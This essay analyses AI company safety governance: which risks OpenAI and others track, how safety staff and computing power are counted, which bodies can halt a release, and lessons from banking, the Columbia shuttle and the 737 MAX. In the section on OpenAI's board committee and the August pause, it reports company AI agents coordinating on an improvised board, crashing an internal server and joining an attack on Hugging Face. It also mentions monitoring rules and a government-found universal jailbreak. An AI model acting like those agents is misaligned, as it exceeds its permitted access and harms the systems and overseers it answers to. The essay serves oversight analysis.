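OpenAI's framework of December 2023 treated persuasion as a danger to track, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The April 2025 version removed it. OpenAI described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. It now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm;
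- OpenAI can measure the ability that would cause it;
- the harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- nobody could have caused it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021;
- its effects are immediate, or there is no feasible way to remedy them.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't meet the criteria but didn't say which ones. A campaign to mislead voters would probably fail the last one, because it works slowly and other people can answer it. OpenAI said it would instead ban the use of its products for political campaigning, investigate influence operations and support laws on labelling AI-generated content. These measures can help OpenAI catch a propagandist who uses ChatGPT, but they don't require it to hold back a model for being extremely persuasive.

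Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a threshold for "harmful manipulation". It had developed new tests for this ability, some with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind thinks that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It saw this as a reason not to impose very costly security measures, but still set a threshold. OpenAI's decision therefore depended on its view of what a threshold is for, as well as on the facts about persuasion.

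EU law brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents in May 2026, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers all four risks on the EU list. However, OpenAI still has no danger levels for manipulation, so the law has not given safety staff a rule for stopping a release because of it. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

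The legal framework also has a lower bar for severe harm, which includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack on a hospital network could easily count. Sixty suicides over a year, each after a different conversation with the same chatbot, would be much harder to classify as a "single incident".

### OpenAI adds emotional reliance to standard testing

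After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes behaved badly in sensitive situations and that it needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. In October, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

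In the new test, another AI model judges whether a model's answers break OpenAI's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that the pass rate rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the version of 3 October. On the new mental health test, it rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

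The two versions were only seven weeks apart, so the problem seems to have taken fairly little effort to fix once OpenAI decided to work on it. But OpenAI created the tests for the same update it was evaluating, which may make the improvement look larger than it was. The tests also measure only the model's answers, so they can't show whether users became less dependent.

The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of emotional reliance. With 800 million weekly users, that's 1.2 million people. If 1 in 500 of them came to grave harm, that would be 2,400 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Nobody knows the true rate, but the calculation shows that a rare harm from a very popular product can reach the scale OpenAI uses for catastrophes.

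Emotional reliance would still probably fail the last criterion, because its effects build up slowly and OpenAI can change the model. It's reasonable to accept more risk of harms that a company can correct after release than of harms it can't, such as a released virus, but only if the company is watching for them. In spring 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. A later update also can't help anyone who has already died.

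A standard test still gives safety staff a number to take to product staff, but it is weaker than a threshold because the people who approve a release can weigh a bad result against the model's other qualities. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* makes a similar distinction, covering content safety and the model's general behaviour separately from the catastrophic risks that Meta's framework governs.

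### Staff and computing power

Public figures for resources are hard to compare because they come from different kinds of sources and count different things. An article on Zico Kolter's list of OpenAI's safety teams said they had about 200 people in total. OpenAI had thousands of employees by then, so the teams would have been 10% of a staff of 2,000, 5% of 4,000 or 2.5% of 8,000. The list also covered other kinds of safety work, so fewer people worked on catastrophic risk.

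Press reports put Google DeepMind's responsibility team at about 90 people. That is about 0.05% of Google's employees, but the percentage means very little because Google has other safety teams and most of its employees don't build AI. The reports don't give separate numbers for staff working on weapons risks and staff working on the psychological effects of chatbots.

The best-known figure for computing power is the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, though this does not show how much the team used. Later commitments from Anthropic and Meta do not include a number. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the company's policy, and Meta promises its Director of Alignment and Risk enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work. Under either commitment, a manager who halved a team could argue that the remaining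 half was sufficient.

Anthropic says it worries about resources for its safety work because that work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This is partly why it publishes safety goals, since missing a public goal is embarrassing. The goals cover security, alignment, safeguards and policy. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched ambitious research projects to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers (Anthropic, 2026). These goals show that Anthropic has projects on catastrophic risk, but not how many people work on them or how that staffing compares with its research on societal impacts.

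Independent gradings can't easily fill this gap. For one indicator in its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute compared the five companies' frameworks with the EU's code, measure by measure. This helps find missing rules, but it doesn't show whether a company has enough staff to apply the rules it has. The institute's outlook could also make the index a poor guide to how a company treats discrimination, even if it is accurate about catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro quote the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark saying in 2023 that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

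### What counts as safety work

Even a company that published all its figures would have to decide what to count as safety work. The invented numbers below show how a company with 4,000 employees might divide that work. Each running total includes the rows above it.

| Work | Staff | Running total, share of staff | Share of computing power | Running total, computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 40 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
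| Research on control and interpretability | 60 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Monitoring use and investigating abuse | 100 | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 200 | 10% | 15% | 20% |

The company could truthfully announce that it devotes a fifth of its computing power to safety, while a critic who counted only tests for dangerous capabilities could put the share at 0.5%. Most of the difference comes from the training in the last row, which uses a lot of computing power. That training also makes the product much better, so product staff would fund most of it even if nobody at the company cared about safety.

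A fairer measure would count only the extra work that the company does for safety's sake. If product staff would have paid for 12 of the 15 percentage points in the last row anyway, 3 remain, and the safety share is 8%. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without its safety team, but an auditor could at least ask who requested each project and whether it continued when it stopped helping the product.

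The same problem affects counts of research, where one decision about definitions can change the result considerably. Strauss and colleagues included fine-tuning and training on feedback in their definition of alignment, and counted 383 of 2,157 company papers as safety and reliability research, or 18% before they divided the credit among institutions. In Delaney and colleagues' narrower count, 39% of safety papers were about improving human feedback and similar methods. If the same fraction applied to the 383 papers, excluding those papers would leave about 234, or 11% of all company papers. This estimate is rough because the two counts cover different companies and years.

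Definitions can also hide a change in priorities. If the company in the table moved 30 people from investigating abuse to training models, its safety headcount would stay at 400, but fewer of those people would be protecting users from fraud.

### Ideology, revenue or the size of the risk

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all have a release threshold for biological weapons risks. People who fear extinction, executives who fear a scandal and officials who fear terrorism would all want one, so it doesn't help explain the companies' priorities. Cases where these groups would choose differently are more informative.

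Anthropic's list fits ideological capture fairly well. The company sets thresholds for dangers that could lead to a global catastrophe but not for cyberattacks, which customers and governments already worry about. OpenAI's list fits less well. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber capability is the only tracked danger that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. For models that become very good at speeding up AI research, OpenAI's High threshold requires only stronger security. A team preoccupied with AI takeover would be very unlikely to leave that gap, although OpenAI lists further checks on misalignment as a possible response if models learn to carry out long attacks without human direction.

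OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked risks to a list of subjects for further research, explaining that it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Ranking risks only by severity would probably have kept nuclear weapons among the tracked risks, so the decision makes more sense for a team that wants risks it can test.

OpenAI says that Meta's earlier framework partly inspired the criteria that kept persuasion off the list. Meta's chief AI scientist was then Yann LeCun, a sceptic of extinction risk. Meta's framework still leaves out harms that develop gradually or that people can partly remedy, which the company handles through other processes. So a rule that prioritises sudden disasters over slow damage can arise without a movement worried about extinction. Meta has since added loss of control to its framework. *Scaling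 How We Build and Test Advanced AI* describes this as part of broadening the risks Meta evaluates as models advance. Companies with quite different outlooks now have similar lists, partly because regulators ask for them.

Commercial interests explain some of the choices better. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, so thresholds for those dangers did little to limit its business at the time. A strict threshold for emotional reliance would have limited it immediately, since nearly half the answers from that August's default model failed the new test. Some companies' policies also allow for commercial concerns. Google DeepMind weighs security against "costs to innovation", and Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as is "commercially practicable".

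In August 2026, OpenAI applied its cyber threshold to Astra, one of its most valuable models, and restricted internal work on it. A company that cared only about revenue would have abandoned its thresholds when they became expensive. Eleven days after the restriction, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave Astra's test results and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to speed up its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. In this case, its priorities changed as the measured danger grew, as we would expect if its safety team had not been captured. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the change, since another attack by its models could have driven customers away.

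Google DeepMind (2025) says it addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". The size of a risk also depends on its probability, which tests can't establish for a danger that has never happened. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in 1 million chance amounts to 10. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the worried participants' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe was still about 170 times the sceptics' after eight weeks of argument. If each group divided a safety budget in proportion to the risks as it saw them, the two budgets would be very different.

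Interpreting the tests also requires judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such decisions were "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance are uncertain too, but they come from people already using its product. The company could therefore use them to estimate how many users a model with a given pass rate would harm, and to set a release threshold that the August 2025 model would have failed.

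## Who can stop a release, and whether independence makes a difference

When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Such a rule works only if someone with the power to enforce it learns in time that a model has reached that level and can speak up without losing their job or a large sum of money.

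### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards before a release, but its members depend on the people they advise. Under the decision rules attached to OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The same executive makes the final decision on each release, including how much remaining risk to accept, and sets spending on safeguards. OpenAI states that its leaders can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

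There is a reasonable case for that last rule, because a group that could block a release by never finishing its review would have a veto nobody had given it. But a member who advises against several releases in one year may worry about being reappointed the next. Other employees provide a small check. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so an executive who overruled the group couldn't count on keeping it secret.

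The board's Safety and Security Committee has much more power on paper. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) controlled by the original non-profit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object in return for commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee stayed with the non-profit. It can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

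In principle, the committee could block a chatbot's release because it made users emotionally dependent, a harm for which OpenAI has no release threshold. In practice, this depends on what counts as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that fought the restructuring and now audits OpenAI's compliance with it, says the company has not publicly explained this.

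Critics doubted from the start that the non-profit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter has since provided some evidence, testifying in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said that nobody had pushed back.

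Kolter had an interest in showing that his committee worked, but he was under oath, and even Not For Private Gain counts his testimony as evidence that OpenAI has kept this commitment. The public doesn't know which models he meant, why the committee wanted more time or how long it got. A two-month delay in which OpenAI lost a lead over Google would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power than a two-day wait for a missing test result. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

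The committee can also act only on what it knows. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on an improvised board in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, and around 700 agents later took part in the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. The attack happened before any release, so the committee could not have prevented it by using its power at the final review.

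The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff. Under the Delaware agreement, the non-profit can call on the company's employees, but those employees would be checking their own managers. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year under the agreements, notes that nine of the non-profit's 11 directors are also on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board. Two of the nine, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

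### The August pause

OpenAI has paused some expensive development work over safety. Fortune (2026) reported in August that this was the first time the company had done so. In its own announcements, OpenAI confirmed the pause but gave a different order of events from the common summary, which is that it paused a large training run because it had rated Astra as Critical.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
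|---|---|
| 7 August | It can't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and is pausing internal work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 1 September | It restarted the large run on 28 August; it now rates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | It is releasing Astra |

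OpenAI slowed down because of the attack on Hugging Face and the preliminary evidence about Astra. It restarted the run four days before it announced the confirmed rating.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI had expected to specify them before any model reached that level. It hadn't done so by August, and some smaller-scale training continued. In its legal framework, OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. By that practice, the halt should have begun on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that it had already met the condition for continuing by announcing stricter controls the same day. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising those controls when it needed them, and so had no earlier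 standard to measure them against.

None of the announcements names the person or body that ordered the pause. The pause shows that OpenAI will accept delay and expense, but not that the advisory group or Kolter's committee could have forced the company to pause.

The rule could also fail at a lower level, where nobody had announced anything. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place a safeguard its framework required for GPT-5.6, which was meant to protect against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use. The framework already required this safeguard at the High level. If the experts were right, nobody had enforced the company's written rule.

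OpenAI's new monitoring system gives more junior staff a way to stop work. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, suspicious activity continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary, whereas the new rule makes pausing the default. This is probably more useful against a fast-moving attack than a board committee that meets every few weeks. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, so product staff have a reason to want less of it.

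### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's outside check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. A special class of stock lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors and eventually a majority. The trustees can't halt a release themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, who could then overrule or replace the chief executive. This process could change the company's direction over a year, but it is poorly suited to stopping an imminent launch. The plan also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

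The Responsible Scaling Officer works much closer to the models. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate, then informed the board and the Trust. This gave the officer a formal role in the decision, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But that year Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who has the standing to disagree with Amodei but also a founder's stake in the company's success.

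Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, plans for handling a dangerous model go to internal bodies such as its Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council. At that time, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the first and co-founder Shane Legg led the second. People that senior can get a launch delayed, but they also share responsibility for the company's results.

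| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | Can it halt a release? | Publicly known to have done so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | No, it only recommends | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Drawn from the non-profit's board | Reports from executives; the chair gets what company directors get | Yes, even below a threshold | Two formal requests for delay |
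| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Decisions shared by the company | Only indirectly, by electing directors | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Shares the decision with the chief executive (2024 policy) | No |
| Google DeepMind's councils | The company | Plans for models that reach a threshold | They can refuse to approve a plan | No |

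A safety body with no record of blocking a release could be strong or weak. A company that expects a strong body to object may fix the model before the formal review, so the body might never have to use its power. OpenAI and Anthropic could make this easier to judge if they waited a year and then published every recommendation their safety bodies made and what the executives did about it.

### Shares, vesting and competitors

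Even people who don't report to the chief executive may gain from a quick release. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a delayed model reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $1.67 billion on paper, about 40 times the $41 million or so it gave in grants that year. This could matter even to directors who aren't greedy, because they could honestly believe that spending the money on curing disease would do more good than another month of testing.

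Employees usually receive shares that vest, meaning they become the employee's property in instalments over several years. Suppose a company grants a researcher $4 million of shares over four years. If it fires him after one year, he keeps $1 million and loses $3 million. A researcher thinking about sending an awkward message to an outside auditor has to consider that risk, even if managers never mention it. The pressure weakens once the shares have vested and he can sell them, because he then loses much less money by quitting.

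Anthropic's stock-market listing therefore has mixed effects. It gives employees a daily price for their shares, so they can see how investors react to a delay. It will also let some of them sell and become financially independent of the company. Public companies must disclose important risks to investors, who can sue if executives mislead them. But investors mainly need to know about risks to their money, and harm to other people may not affect the share price for years. OpenAI is reportedly planning its own listing for 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the listing.

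Competition affects everyone in the company, including those without shares. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements for a kind of danger if a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

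The reasoning is that a safeguard protects fewer people when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The conditions also prevent OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than its competitor's. But they would let a company with excellent safeguards weaken them until they were only slightly better than a careless competitor's. A safety official who objected would have to argue that the last, small improvement in safety was worth losing customers for.

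### Laws and outside evaluators

Outside rules can help such an official by making some safeguards compulsory for everyone.

| Rule | Timing | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| White House accord | Teams and auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary promises by six companies |
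| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits |

The trade publication The Paypers reported the New York details, and the law firm Morrison Foerster reported the Illinois date. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue above which the law's main duties apply. Publicity may therefore deter a company more than the fine.

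SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer writes that framework itself. OpenAI wrote a separate framework for SB 53 in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain points out that it lacks the Preparedness Framework's commitment to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI does promise in the SB 53 framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework where its practices go beyond the law. But California could penalise OpenAI for breaking the weaker SB 53 framework, not the Preparedness Framework. The SB 53 framework does help the board committee in one way, because OpenAI must present material changes to the committee and publish its reasons within 30 days.

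The California law also protects employees who report danger, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger.

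Those limits leave large gaps. The law doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators or reporters, so it would be little help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October firings. A product manager who noticed a danger wouldn't qualify, because managing such risks isn't part of the job. Someone who found that a chatbot was making users ill would usually have to rely on other laws. People who work on catastrophic risk therefore have both this legal protection and company thresholds that their colleagues lack.

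Outside evaluators can find problems that staff have missed or prefer not to mention, but they have little power over a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that got round its safeguards generally. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version to check.

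An evaluator's independence also depends on its contract. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI reviewed the text before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR (2026) reported an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidentiality, and said it had changed none of its own conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". METR deserves credit for that warning, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to make its access sound better than it is.

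The terms have since become more formal. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The staff fired in October had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, and METR's inclusion is evidence against that. The protocols will face a harder test when one of these groups wants to publish something that would delay a launch.

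Some former insiders want to make auditing a profession with its own standards. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, now runs AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI has defined four levels of assurance, so that a quick look at public documents can't pass for a deep investigation. The same review describes tests in which, as three Google DeepMind researchers put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so the company can't train its model to pass them.

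The December deadlines require none of this. A company could meet them by hiring an auditor, choosing the auditor's questions and paying its bill.

### Banks, a space shuttle and an airliner

Other industries have long employed people to check work that their own employer wants to finish. The best statistical evidence comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in 2013, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk managers were. It measured, among other things:

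- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was a senior executive;
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- how often the board's risk committee met, and whether its members had experience in banking.

They measured extreme risk by a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 days). Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2008 financial crisis had lower extreme risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year tended to be followed by lower extreme risk and higher profits in the next.

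This doesn't prove that the risk officers caused the difference. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. But the finding suggests that a safety official's rank and pay may matter in an AI company, as well as formal independence. The index counted all three, and an official whom nobody important listens to would score badly, however independent. A similar index for AI companies would need the head of safety's rank and pay, which companies rarely publish.

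The space shuttle *Columbia* shows what can happen when safety staff depend on the programme they check. In January 2003, insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers tried three times to get photographs of the damage in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam strike did. Safety staff, who relied on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, attended the meetings about the strike but stayed passive. Engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. The board recommended a technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule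 and the sole power to grant exceptions to technical requirements.

James, the intern in Ali and colleagues' study of ethics staff, faced the same reversed burden of proof when his company wanted evidence that a harm would cost it more than slowing down would. OpenAI's 30-minute rule restores the usual burden of proof, at least for its security alarms. But OpenAI's safety budget comes from the executives who want to launch the model, which is roughly the arrangement the board wanted NASA to end.

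The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is the closest parallel to an internal team that has to satisfy an outside authority. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. America's aviation regulator had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the regulator while Boeing paid them. In September 2020, after an 18-month inquiry, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published a report citing a 2016 Boeing survey. In that survey, 39% of the employees who responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

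The inquiry also found cases where the regulator's managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing. Moving a decision outside the company therefore isn't enough if the outsiders depend on the company for information or want it to succeed. The Trump administration, which wants American companies to stay ahead of China, could have the same problem when it judges whether their safety teams are adequate.

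### Limits of the comparison

All three cases support the idea that people check others' work more effectively when those others don't control their careers. The banking study is the most useful because it compares stronger and weaker arrangements across many firms. The other two start from disasters. Investigators who know that a shuttle broke up will find flaws in its safety office, but they don't learn how many similar offices never had an accident.

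The comparison with banking and aviation also fails in some ways. A bank's risk officer protects the bank from losses, so shareholders have a reason to give that officer power, but much of the harm from an AI model falls on people who own no part of the company. Aviation has detailed certification rules and decades of accident data. An AI safety team often has to argue about a danger that nobody has measured well, so an independent official who wanted to stop a release would have fewer rules and less data to cite.

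People who don't depend on a company for money can still share its assumptions. NASA had photographs showing that foam fell off on most earlier shuttle flights, and engineers as well as managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. An engineer with a separate budget but the same experience might have agreed with them. AI companies face a similar problem with catastrophic risk. The first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust included Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit, and Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neither needed Anthropic's share price to rise, but both came from circles that already gave AI catastrophe a great deal of weight.

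Overseers who share a safety team's priorities can protect against commercial capture, and they may be right about the danger, but they are a poor defence against ideological capture because they won't notice what the team has left out. METR can tell OpenAI that its tests for dangerous abilities are weak, but it has no particular reason to ask how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers over six months. To avoid this, a company would have to appoint some overseers with other concerns, such as a psychiatrist or a consumer-protection lawyer.

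OpenAI already has advisers of that kind on its wellbeing council. They opposed erotic conversations in ChatGPT but could only advise. Kolter's committee could have ordered a halt, if OpenAI counts harm to a user's mental health as a safety issue.
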